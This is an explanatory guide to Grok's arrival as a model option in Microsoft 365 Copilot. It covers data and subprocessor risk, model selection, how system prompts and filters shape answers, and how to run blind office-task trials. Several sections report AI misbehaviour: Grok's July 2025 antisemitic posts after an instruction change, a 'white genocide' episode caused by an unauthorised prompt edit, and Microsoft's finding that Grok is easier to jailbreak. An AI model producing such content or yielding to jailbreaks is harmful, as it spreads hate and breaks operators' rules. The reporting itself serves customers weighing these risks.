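The closest comparison is OpenAI, which became a subprocessor two months before SpaceXAI. In *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, a note for Directions on Microsoft, Berry (2026) treats this as a change in risk because another company now handles the data, even though the contract stayed much the same. Berry also found it unclear how users would tell the two kinds of OpenAI model apart in the menu. This is less of a problem with Grok because users can pick it by name, but those who let Copilot choose may not know in advance where a request will go.

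The contract is the best argument for allowing Grok. An organisation that already lets staff use Claude in Copilot, or OpenAI's models on OpenAI's servers, has accepted that an outside AI company may process its documents under Microsoft's terms. To refuse SpaceXAI the same role, it would need a reason specific to SpaceXAI or to the documents. If Grok is blocked, staff who like it might paste the same documents into personal Grok accounts, where Microsoft's terms don't apply. The administrator can also easily reverse a decision to allow Grok.

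Against that, each extra supplier is one more place where a breach or a mistake can expose the data, and a contract mainly settles who is responsible afterwards. Microsoft's commitments can also have gaps. In its notice about OpenAI, Microsoft promised its usual data protection "except as otherwise disclosed" in its documentation, and the exceptions turned out to be substantial. Jain lists four certifications or audit reports that are missing for the models OpenAI operates:

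- SOC 1 Type 2, an auditor's report on controls that affect customers' financial reporting
- PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data
- HITRUST, a security certification common in American healthcare
- FedRAMP High, the FedRAMP level for the most sensitive unclassified data

Jain doesn't cover SpaceXAI, but companies shouldn't assume that a newer supplier, in a preview, has certifications that OpenAI lacks. For example, a retailer with card numbers in its spreadsheets should not give Grok access to those files until it has seen evidence of PCI DSS compliance.

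Advisers on similar changes tend to divide customers by how sensitive their data is. When Anthropic became a subprocessor, CCP, an Australian IT consultancy, advised firms in law, finance and health, and anyone holding personal information at scale, to turn Anthropic's models off, carry out a review, and turn them back on if the business case was good enough. It thought other businesses might do better to leave the models on, as long as they made that choice deliberately. Judeper's guide gave stricter advice on SpaceXAI, recommending that regulated financial firms keep its models off until they had completed a vendor-risk and legal review. That advice predates SpaceXAI's subprocessor status, so customers no longer need to review its separate data terms, but reviewing the supplier itself still makes sense.

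Data protection regulators have said little that bears directly on Grok in Copilot. In the most relevant case, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse concluded in November 2025 that organisations could use Microsoft 365 in line with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to PPC Land, this followed three years of negotiations, and Microsoft had to address seven deficiencies, including poor notice of new subprocessors. It responded in part by committing to six months' notice for most suppliers. Six months later it cut the period to 30 days for AI suppliers. Customers in Hesse can't use Grok, but the case shows that a regulator considered time to review a new supplier important enough to negotiate over.

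On balance, Grok adds little contractual risk for an organisation that already uses outside models in Copilot for routine documents. For regulated or confidential material, the unresolved questions about data location, retention and certification are good reasons to wait. Where an organisation has both kinds of material, an administrator can give Grok to a team that writes sales presentations and withhold it from the team that handles patient records.

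A pilot also keeps the paperwork manageable. When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), tried Copilot, it drafted an impact assessment for about 30 users and planned to revise it before any wider rollout. An impact assessment is a formal study of the risks to people whose data an organisation handles.

### Questions to answer before turning Grok on

Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a data and AI lawyer quoted by PPC Land, drew up five questions about Microsoft's shorter notice period, mostly about who in the organisation is responsible for what. The last three questions below build on his. The others are about Grok itself, and readers should be able to get answers to most of them from Microsoft or its current documentation.

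1. Which documents will the chosen users work on with Grok, and what else can Copilot fetch for them?
2. Where does SpaceXAI process the data, and does that fit the organisation's location rules?
3. How long does SpaceXAI keep prompts and answers, and can its staff read them?
4. Will Microsoft confirm in writing that SpaceXAI may not train on the data and that the Customer Copyright Commitment covers Grok during the preview?
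5. Which certifications does the organisation need, and does SpaceXAI's service have them?
6. Do the organisation's contracts with its own clients allow another company to process their documents, or require it to tell them first?
7. Who reads Microsoft's notices about subprocessors, and who decides whether to accept a new one?
8. Can that person update the risk assessment within 30 days?
9. If the organisation turns Grok off later, will any work that depends on it stop?

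## Choosing between Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok

Users who have access to Grok pick it from the drop-down model menu in the Copilot pane beside their document. A screenshot that Quintet published with the September news shows the menu's four options, Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok, under the heading "General use". *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold* (Anderson, 2026) includes a picture of the same menu with Auto selected and the cursor on Grok.

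The menu varies. An earlier Excel menu listed individual versions, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft Office. Its article *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) notes that some users also see options such as "Quick response" and "Think Deeper".

### Selecting Grok in each app

Microsoft gives step-by-step instructions for PowerPoint. Microsoft's *Choose your model when editing with Copilot in PowerPoint* names only ChatGPT and Claude, but the steps for Grok should be the same:

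1. Open PowerPoint and sign in with the work account.
2. Select Home, then Copilot, to open the pane.
3. Check that the PowerPoint selector appears in the chat box, which means that Copilot is in editing mode.
4. Open the model menu and pick Grok. If the menu isn't in the chat box, look under Settings.
5. Type the request.

According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*, Excel users choose a model from a menu in a top corner of the Copilot pane before they send a request. Word has a similar menu. If it isn't in the Copilot pane, it may be under Settings, as it is in PowerPoint.

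In PowerPoint, a model choice such as Grok lasts until the user closes the app. Copilot then goes back to Auto. Microsoft states this rule for PowerPoint, and Word and Excel may work differently, so users who want a particular model may need to check the menu each time they open an app.

Microsoft's PowerPoint instructions don't mention a label showing which model produced a result. If that will matter later, the user should note the model when drafting the slide, though with Auto they may not be able to tell which one was used.

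### What Auto does

When a user leaves the menu on Auto, Copilot chooses the model, and Microsoft explains only briefly how. In a post about Excel from the time of GPT-5.2, Microsoft wrote that Copilot "will attempt to choose the best model for you". "Best" could mean the most accurate model, the fastest, or the cheapest that is good enough, and these often differ.

AI products commonly make this choice with a classifier, a small model that reads the request and passes it to whichever larger model seems most suitable. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) names Copilot among the products that often work this way. A classifier might choose a fast model to shorten a sentence and a stronger one to reconcile two forecasts.

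Auto's choice probably also depends on which model Microsoft prefers at the time. Claude became the default in several Office apps in the spring of 2026, and GPT-5.6 replaced it in July, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. The same request on Auto could well have gone to Claude in June and GPT in August, without the user changing anything.

Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* reports that once an administrator has enabled the integration, users can let Copilot pick the best model or choose GPT, Claude or Grok themselves. This leaves open whether Auto can pick Grok, which matters a good deal to an organisation deciding whether to turn on SpaceXAI.

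The nearest precedent is the Anthropic setting, which Microsoft says lets Copilot use Anthropic's models "by default when generating or refining content". Shintaku describes the SpaceXAI switch as the same type, so turning it on may let Copilot send documents to Grok without anyone choosing Grok. But Microsoft might keep Grok out of Auto during the preview, since it wants to learn how people use Grok. An organisation should assume that Auto can use Grok until Microsoft says otherwise, and give access only to staff whose documents may go to SpaceXAI. If one of those staff has a document that shouldn't go there, they can pick GPT or Claude for it.

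Auto may also use Microsoft's own MAI models. Office Watch suspects that Microsoft could do this to cut its costs without telling customers, and cites a report that Microsoft had moved some Excel and Outlook features to MAI models. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. The motive is speculation, but Office Watch's advice makes sense either way: Auto is fine for simple requests, but for complex work it is better to know which model is in use.

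Windows Central's reporter expects extra suppliers to provide protection against outages. For someone on Auto, this would work only if Copilot automatically moved requests away from a failed supplier. Otherwise the user would have to switch models by hand.

### Which version of Grok is in use

Microsoft didn't name a version at launch, and the September menu shows only "Grok". Grok 4.6 was the newest version on 12 September. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, when GitHub began adding it to GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 2026), so buckleyPLANET's October release date is too late. GitHub's menu shows programmers which version they are using.

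Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint may have moved to Grok 4.7 since then. Microsoft has updated the GPT and Claude options quickly, and it could have updated Grok without announcing it. A dated list of Copilot news from Microsoft has no entry about Grok between 22 September and 11 November, but it also has none for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached Copilot in October. The missing Grok entry is therefore only weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

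Grok 4.6 remains the best guess for the launch version, and the version in use in December could be 4.6, 4.7 or something older and cheaper. These models differ considerably. buckleyPLANET reports that Grok 4.6 starts at $2 per million input tokens, ten times the price of Grok 4.1 Fast. Musk delayed Grok 4.7 shortly before its release because it gave up too early on hard tasks and didn't check its work rigorously enough, according to a post that Quintet quotes. SpaceXAI may have fixed this before the release.

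Language models often get their own version number wrong, so an organisation that needs to know which version of Grok it is using should ask Microsoft rather than Grok.

### The other models in the three apps

The GPT and Claude options have changed several times since Grok joined them. The table lists the additions to Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who can use it in the three apps |
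|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Grok | Frontier customers outside the EU, EFTA countries and UK, if an administrator turns it on |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Copilot users, with Anthropic enabled for Claude |
| Early October | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Copilot users, in phases, with Anthropic enabled for Claude |
| 20 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Eligible Copilot users worldwide |
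| 20 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier users |

Quickenden (2026) covers the two September models in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* and adds that Microsoft's own models were "coming soon". Microsoft also announced Claude Fable 5.2 for Copilot on 11 November.

The November additions matter most to people in the Grok preview. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), most customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra only in Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio, but Frontier users can also use it in Copilot Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Comparisons of Grok with the GPT option from September are therefore already out of date. Everyone with Grok in Word is in Frontier, so most of them should be able to compare it with Astra if their administrator allows both models.

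Microsoft limits how much each person can use the premium models, though it doesn't expect most people to reach the limit. Office Watch reports that users get a warning as they approach it and can then switch to Auto or another model. Before starting a large job, it helps to know which other model does it acceptably.

### What stays the same and what may differ

Switching models doesn't change which files a user can access. Microsoft confirmed that with the GPT-6.2 models, Work IQ, Copilot's search of a user's work data, stays within existing permissions. The same should be true of Grok, because the search is part of Copilot.

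The apps' features should also stay the same. In Excel, for example, users can set rules for a workbook and save repeatable tasks as skills, both of which belong to Copilot rather than to any one model. Models may still differ in how well they follow a rule.

Microsoft warns that different models may give different results for the same request. One may solve a problem that another gets wrong, or write two pages where another writes two paragraphs. Their formulas can also differ in ways that are hard to see. For example, two formulas may both add up a column correctly, but only one may still be right after someone inserts a row.

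The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 139 tokens per second and GPT-6.1 Sol at 64, according to Office Watch. At those speeds, Sonnet would write an answer of about 750 words in roughly 7 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol in roughly 16, not counting any time spent reasoning first. Office Watch gives no speed for Grok.

### How Grok has done in tests

Grok's best-known result came in August, when Grok 4.6 placed roughly third on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which combines many kinds of test into one score. In the VentureBeat report that buckleyPLANET cites for this, Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 was Copilot's preferred model family at the time, so Microsoft was adding a model about as capable overall as the one most Copilot users already had.

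Grok's August rank is a poor guide to how it compares with the models now beside it in the menu, because those models have changed since. In early October, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 56 and GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 52, according to Office Watch, whose comparison doesn't include Grok. The GPT option has had another update since then.

Office Watch also describes a test by DataCamp, a company that teaches data skills, in which GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 each built an app. GPT-6.1 Sol built its app more carefully, while Sonnet 5.5 finished faster and in fewer turns. The test did not include Grok, and building an app differs considerably from writing a board paper.

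None of these results ranks Grok against the current GPT and Claude models on documents, spreadsheets or slides. A combined score can't show which model is better at these tasks, because a model may have a high average due to mathematics or programming and still produce poor slides.

Results from SpaceXAI's own service also might not show how well Grok performs in Copilot, even on office tasks. The model version may differ, and Microsoft adds its own system prompt, which affects more than the tone. The tools differ too. If SpaceXAI's Word add-in produces a good report, its web search may have contributed as much as the model. In Copilot, the answer also depends on which emails and files Work IQ finds.

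A single model's results can vary with its settings. Developers can often choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and more effort usually costs more. Office Watch's cost comparison lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.13 per task on low and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $0.59 on medium, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Likewise, a Grok score achieved at high effort may not apply to Copilot if Microsoft runs Grok at a lower setting. Users with an ordinary Copilot licence pay a flat fee, so the price per task matters to Microsoft rather than to them.

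### One task in each app

Suppose Dana wants to check in Word whether a supplier's contract matches what the supplier offered in spring. Auto would do for a plain summary, but this task takes judgement, so Claude is the sensible first choice. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* advises switching to Claude Opus for that kind of work. It also advises choosing by how hard the thinking is rather than how long the document is, so even a two-page contract can justify using the stronger model. The guide predates Grok and the latest GPT models, and GPT-6.2 Sol may do just as well. Grok could be useful for a second reading, since a model from another company may find a clause that Claude missed. But if the contract is confidential, the open questions about how SpaceXAI handles data may rule Grok out.

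Suppose the total in an Excel forecast workbook is wrong and nobody knows why. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Excel?* recommends Claude Opus for tracing long chains of formulas and finding errors across a workbook, so Dana could start with Claude. Auto is a weaker choice because she wouldn't know which model had checked the workbook. Windows Central says Grok is strong at mathematics and multi-step logic, which is a reason to try it, but cites no test. Musk's remark about careless checking is a reason for caution if Copilot now uses Grok 4.7. Whichever model Dana picks, she should check the corrected total herself.

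Suppose she has to turn the quarter's results into ten PowerPoint slides for a team meeting. Auto is good enough for a first draft. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in PowerPoint?* treats full decks and client presentations as the cases where choosing a model may be worth the trouble. Speed measurements favour Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra is worth trying for a Frontier user with a difficult deck.

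Grok is easiest to justify here, because Dana knows the results and can see within a minute whether the slides are good. If the draft from Auto disappoints her, she can run the same request on another model before rewriting it, as Office Watch generally advises. She should save a copy of the first deck beforehand, because Copilot changes the open presentation in editing mode.

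## How Microsoft's instructions keep Grok's answers professional

Grok is known for jokes and provocations on X, but Windows Central reported on 14 September 2026 that Grok's answers in Copilot will stay professional because models from subprocessors work under "Microsoft's system prompts and enterprise guardrails". This article is the main source for the claim. It quotes Microsoft on other points but doesn't attribute this one to the company, so the claim is probably the reporter's own inference. Shintaku, who works for Microsoft, doesn't mention tone in his summary of the announcement.

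The inference is reasonable. In its application card for Copilot, which explains how the product works and where it can fail, Microsoft confirms that it gives the model instructions to guide its behaviour, partly so that Copilot meets "user expectations". Microsoft has also written instructions for Grok before. In Foundry, its service for developers, it attached a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers can't turn off.

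But this evidence doesn't show what Microsoft tells Grok about tone in Word. Microsoft hasn't published the system prompt, so it's unclear whether it mentions professional language or whether Grok gets the same text as GPT and Claude. The application card gives one sample line, "communicate in the user's language of choice". In a transparency note on the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2026) gives another, which forbids content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm. Microsoft offers both only as examples of what such a prompt may include.

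### From the system prompt to the answer

A system prompt works because the model reads it together with the user's request. The details vary between products, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The product puts together one long text. The system prompt normally comes first, followed by the conversation so far, any work material and the user's latest request. If the request is ambiguous, Copilot may first use a model to add detail to it.
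2. Markers in the text separate the operator's instructions from the user's words.
3. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given everything in the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones.
4. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The system prompt stays in the text the model reads as it writes, so it can affect every word of the answer. If the prompt specifies plain business English, the model becomes more likely to write "rose" than "went bananas". The model is the same on X and in Word.

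Models learn to follow such instructions in training. A model that has only learned to predict text might treat a system prompt as the opening of a document and continue it. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and reward answers that follow the instructions. In some of these examples, the operator and the user want different things. If a cookery site's operator limits the model to questions about food and a user asks about football, the developer rewards an answer that politely stays with food. After many such examples, the model tends to favour the operator's instructions when they conflict with the user's request.

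This tendency is less reliable than a rule in ordinary software. When Copilot checks whether Dana may open a file, the same permissions always produce the same result. A model's answers vary, and it will occasionally fail to follow an instruction that it usually follows. Microsoft describes AI services as "fallible and probabilistic".

Most requests don't conflict with the system prompt. The prompt sets a default, and users can usually ask for something else within its limits. If a user asks for a funny toast for a colleague's leaving party, a joke is the right answer and doesn't mean Microsoft's instructions have failed.

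Models tend to pick up the style of the text they receive, so the material Grok works with also affects its tone. On X, it often replies to jokes, insults and arguments, while in Word it may receive a twelve-page contract. Grok would probably write more soberly in Word even if Microsoft's prompt contained no instructions about tone, so a sober answer there doesn't prove that the prompt contains any.

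The following example illustrates how much the instructions alone can change an answer. Suppose Dana's workbook shows that travel spending rose from $40,000 to $52,000 in the third quarter, and that a sales conference accounts for $9,000 of the increase. She asks why spending rose. The two system prompts and answers below are invented, and neither prompt comes from Microsoft or SpaceXAI.

| | Plain version | Playful version |
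|---|---|---|
| Invented system prompt | You help office workers with their files. Write in plain, neutral business English. Take all figures from the open file. Don't joke unless the user asks for it. | You are a witty companion. Keep your answers lively and tease the user a little. Take all figures from the open file. |
| Possible answer | Travel spending rose 30%, from $40,000 to $52,000. The sales conference accounted for $9,000 of the $12,000 increase. | Somebody enjoyed the minibar! Travel spending jumped 30%, from $40,000 to $52,000, and $9,000 of the extra $12,000 went on the sales conference. |

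Both answers give the same figures, but Dana could paste only the plain one into a report. The playful answer also suggests a cause, the minibar, that isn't in the workbook.

### Why a sober answer can still be wrong

Suppose the plain answer had said that travel spending rose 23%. This is an easy mistake, because the $12,000 increase is 23% of the new total of $52,000 and 30% of the old one. The sentence would sound just as professional as the correct one, because an instruction about tone affects how the model words a figure but doesn't make it check the arithmetic.

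An instruction to use only the open file helps more, but it isn't a guarantee either. Microsoft warns that Copilot's document summaries may include information that isn't in the documents. It also warns about overreliance, where people accept a wrong answer because the mistake is hard to see. Calm, well-organised writing can make this worse, because readers often take it as a sign of care.

The same is true of impartiality. A model can compare two suppliers in neutral language and still leave out the best argument for one of them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that in July 2025, the working notes Grok 4 produced before answering showed it searching for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, said it intended to correct this in the model itself. The case is old, and Grok may not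 be able to search X from inside Copilot, but an instruction to sound professional wouldn't remove this kind of bias.

### Training, filters and review before release

The system prompt is one of four things that determine what Dana sees. SpaceXAI trains the model, and Microsoft writes the prompt, runs the filters and reviews the whole product before release.

| Layer | What it can do | What it can't do |
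|---|---|---|
| Training | Give the model its knowledge, abilities and habits | Fit the model to each product that uses it |
| System prompt | Set the tone, the format and the limits on subjects | Add a skill that the model lacks, or make it obey every time |
| Content filters | Stop harmful requests and answers | Correct a mistaken, one-sided or flippant answer |
| Review before release | Delay, change or stop a launch | Check each answer afterwards |

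The filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as violence or hate speech. In the consumer version of Copilot, they check the request, the conversation so far and the system prompt before the main model answers. In the version for organisations, Copilot also checks the answer before returning it to the app. When a filter flags an answer, Copilot can withhold it or steer the user to a different topic.

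These filters would probably catch hateful text, but not ordinary rudeness. If Grok called a sales forecast "adorable", the remark would embarrass Dana in front of her manager, but it wouldn't fall into any of the categories Microsoft lists. Copilot depends mostly on the model's training and the system prompt to prevent such remarks.

Filters can also block legitimate work. A personnel officer who asks for a summary of a harassment complaint may need Copilot to handle abusive language. Microsoft gives administrators and users some control over filtering in Copilot Chat, but Copilot Chat isn't part of the Grok preview, so the same controls may not apply to Grok in Word.

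It isn't entirely clear which filters apply to Grok. *Protecting customers with AI Guardrails in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Shintaku, 2025) described system prompting as only part of Microsoft's protection, which also included a content filter in Azure OpenAI Service, where Copilot's models then ran. Grok most likely runs on SpaceXAI's servers, so that filter may not cover it. Copilot's own checks on the answers it receives should still apply. SpaceXAI may also have safeguards, since Microsoft notes that subprocessors' models can come with their own safety measures in addition to Microsoft's.

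In *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft (2025) says that its review of a new model covers security, privacy, accessibility and Responsible AI. The model also goes through red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The application card lists the risks that Microsoft has tested for in Copilot:

- hateful or unfair content
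- sexual content
- violence
- self-harm
- reproduction of protected material, such as copyrighted text
- attempts to make the model break its rules, whether they come from the user or from text in a file
- insecure computer code
- unsupported claims about people's characteristics

The list doesn't include tone, but Microsoft's separate quality tests come closer to assessing it because evaluators also judged whether answers suited their context. For some measures, Microsoft used a language model to grade far more answers than people could read. But the card dates from February 2026 and names models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its account of testing shows how Microsoft evaluates Copilot but not how well Grok performed.

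In the 2025 post, Microsoft also advised customers against doing a completely new risk assessment when it changes a model, arguing that data handling and the surrounding safety systems stay the same. That argument is weaker for Grok because another company handles the data and because Grok has done worse than other models in Microsoft's safety tests.

### The July 2025 episode

Grok's best-known failure shows how much an operator's instructions matter. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments on X, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*. On 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

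xAI blamed a different change. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code "upstream" of the bot on X, meaning software that does its work before the model answers. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that xAI no longer meant to use, according to the statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Grok then repeated and amplified views that it found in the posts around it.

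The faulty update was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account on the evening of 8 July, though people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI deleted posts, removed the old code and reorganised the system around the bot. It promised to publish the new system prompt, as JNS reports in *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*.

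In its apology, xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted by KOST 103.5 in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, the episode is fairly reassuring for Copilot customers, because Microsoft writes Copilot's prompt and a mistake in the instructions for a bot on X wouldn't affect Copilot's answers.

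xAI's explanation is probably incomplete, though. Instructions can only bring out what a model is able and inclined to write, and a model with stronger training against hate speech might have refused under the same instructions. Czopek concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on all likely played a role. The Decoder is harsher and calls xAI's account "a flimsy excuse". It traces the trouble to Musk's wish to make Grok a political counterweight to other chatbots, and notes that xAI publishes little about how it trains the model.

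Changes to Grok's instructions had also caused trouble earlier that year, before the July episode. In February, an xAI engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Later, an employee changed the prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI responded with new controls on who could edit the prompt, constant monitoring and a plan to publish the text on GitHub. These measures didn't prevent the July episode. By xAI's account, the instructions that caused it came in through other code, so controls on the main prompt may not have covered them.

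A published prompt may not show everything a model receives, because other software may add text to it. Publication did let outsiders see the line about politically incorrect claims. But if Microsoft released Copilot's prompt, customers would still need to know whether SpaceXAI's service adds its own instructions.

A repeat is less likely in Copilot than on X because Copilot's answers go to one user instead of the public, Microsoft's filters check them, and the surrounding text is mostly the organisation's own. But this privacy also makes problems harder to notice. X users were the first to notice both of the earlier incidents because Grok's replies were public. If a change to Copilot's instructions made Grok slightly sarcastic, each user might see one odd answer and assume it was a fluke.

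A later scandal involved a different product, Grok's image tools, which people used from late 2025 to make sexualised fake pictures of real people, including minors. buckleyPLANET lists investigations by the UK regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general, among others. The scandal is relevant to whether an organisation wants SpaceXAI as a supplier, but it isn't evidence about the tone of Grok's text in Word.

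### How well Grok keeps to its instructions

The July posts caused considerable concern inside Microsoft, which was preparing to offer Grok 4 to developers. The company spent the rest of the month red teaming the model and then offered it only in a restricted preview, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft had usually released OpenAI's new models on Azure as soon as they came out.

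Microsoft eventually made Grok 4 more widely available, with a content filter on by default. In the announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft told developers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and that they should add their own checks and monitor its answers. Copilot users don't build such checks themselves, so they depend on Microsoft to add them and monitor the answers.

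Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4* says that safety evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others that Microsoft sells directly through Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its rules. It came out on 9 July 2025, the day after the worst posts, so this finding doesn't settle what caused them. But it does suggest that the instructions on X weren't the only cause of Grok's problems.

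Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* and *Grok 4.3* reach similar conclusions about two later versions, describing each as less safe than the other models, with higher risks of hateful, sexual or violent content and of successful jailbreaks. Because the weakness appeared in three versions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one test. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 may be better, and Microsoft hasn't said which version Copilot uses. Still, these findings are the best available reason to doubt that Grok will follow Microsoft's instructions as reliably as GPT or Claude.

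Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, the catalogue page for a faster version, however, reports that protective measures such as system prompts cut the success rate of attacks to "near-zero". This is compatible with the poorer comparisons, because a prompt can greatly improve a model that starts out weak, and the result depends on which attacks the testers try. It suggests that Microsoft can improve Grok a lot with good instructions, which is roughly what Windows Central assumed.

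But resistance to attack isn't quite the same as keeping a professional tone. A jailbreak test uses requests designed to make the model fail, and most office workers never write one. Dana is more likely to have a long conversation about a budget, paste in a sarcastic email thread and ask for a short reply to it. A model that is easy to jailbreak could still handle this well every time, while one that refuses every dangerous request could pick up the thread's sarcasm.

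To measure that, someone would have to give Grok many ordinary office requests under Copilot's real system prompt and count the unsuitable answers. Microsoft could do this more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the prompt. A customer can run a smaller test on its own documents.

Even a low rate of answers with an unsuitable tone would be noticeable in a large organisation. If, for illustration, the rate were one in 1,000, a company with 500 users who each make ten requests a day would get about five such answers daily. Most would do no harm, because the user would notice the problem and fix it. The risk is higher when nobody reads the text closely, for instance in the speaker notes of a forty-slide deck.

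Users who get such an answer can report it with the thumbs-down button under the response. Administrators can review this feedback in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Several complaints about tone in the same week could be the first sign that Microsoft has changed the prompt or the model.

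## Testing Grok on office work before relying on it

Nobody appears to have published a first-hand trial of Grok in Copilot by early December 2026, so a team that wants to know whether Grok suits its work has to run its own. The closest published tests come from CIAOPS, a consultancy. *GPT 6.2 Astra beats Sol and Opus 5.5* is part of a CIAOPS series, begun in July, that compares the reports different Copilot models write from the same research prompt. Grok has judged some of these reports but hasn't written any. Most of the recent tests took place in Copilot Cowork, which isn't part of the Grok preview.

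### Running the trial

Suppose Dana's finance team now uses GPT in Copilot and wants to know whether Grok would be better. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect 60 requests that colleagues have really made, 20 each from Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with the files they used. Include routine work as well as hard cases, and leave out any document that shouldn't go to SpaceXAI.
2. Write an answer key before running anything. For each task, someone who knows the work lists the correct figures and the points a good answer must cover.
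3. Run each task once with Grok and once with GPT, using the same wording, a fresh copy of the file and a new chat.
4. Hide the models. A colleague who won't be scoring tosses a coin for each task to decide which answer becomes A and which becomes B, and removes anything that names the model.
5. Have two reviewers score both answers separately and then say which they would rather use. If they disagree, a third colleague decides.

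To keep the comparison fair, Dana should pick GPT by name, because Auto might choose Grok, and check the menu each time she reopens PowerPoint. The same person should run both versions of a task, since Copilot can fetch only what that person is allowed to open. It is also safer to keep the first answer out of the team's shared files until the second run is finished, or Copilot might use it as a source.

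The reviewers need written criteria, or one may reward elegant prose while the other counts mistakes.

| Measure | What reviewers record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The number of wrong facts, figures or formulas, with a separate count of those that could change a decision |
| Completeness | The share of the points in the answer key that the answer covers |
| Tone | Ready to send, needs rewording, or unprofessional |
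| Editing time | Minutes of checking and correcting before the work is fit to use |

Editing time is often the most useful of the four, because a draft that arrives in ten seconds saves no time if it takes an hour to fix. Reviewers learn the task while editing the first answer, which can make the second quicker to edit. But since a coin toss decided which answer is A, they can always start with A without favouring either model on average.

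At the end, the reviewers should guess which answers came from Grok. If they are right far more than half the time, they were able to recognise it, and their preferences may partly reflect what they think of Grok or Musk.

### What mistakes look like in each app

Tests by Lv, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported in *Mind the Gap* (2026), give an idea of how many mistakes to expect. They gave seven AI models 200 practical tasks from China's national computer exam, covering all three apps and marked with 7,118 automatic checks. When the models had one attempt to write a program that edited the file, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 36.6% of the points. An agent using GPT-5.5, which could run its program, see what went wrong and try again, earned 68.8%. It did best in Excel, with 82%, and worst in Word, with 57%.

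Newer models may well do better, and the exam tests formatting much more than facts. Nearly all of Grok 4.1 Fast's programs failed to run, so its score of 2.8% is weak evidence of how Grok performs in Copilot. On 23 tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent did worse than the same model did in a single attempt, sometimes because its later changes damaged a document that already worked. Reviewers testing Copilot's editing mode should therefore check the whole file, not only the part Copilot was asked to change.

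In Word, the most serious failures are invented facts and sources. A summary of a supplier's contract might mention a 60-day notice period that isn't there, or cite clause 14 when the contract has only twelve. The reviewer should check every name, date, figure and quotation against the original, and confirm that each cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

In Excel, the typical failure is a formula that runs but calculates the wrong thing. If the data runs to row 52 and the formula adds up rows 2 to 48, the total will look reasonable and Excel may show no error. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that an error in an AI-made formula may be repeated everywhere the formula is reused, so forty consistent rows don't show that it is correct. The reviewer should open the formula, check its range, work out one result independently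 and then change an input to see whether the total moves by the right amount.

On slides, the problem is often a claim that goes beyond the evidence. If the workbook shows that sales rose 4% after a price cut, "Customers love our new pricing" is a guess about why. The reviewer should write the source cell or page next to each claim in the slides and speaker notes, and cut or soften any claim that has none. Good results in the other apps don't show that Grok will do well in PowerPoint. In the office tests of *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), models generally did better on Word and Excel files than on presentations, and did relatively poorly on loosely specified requests, such as making a file look better.

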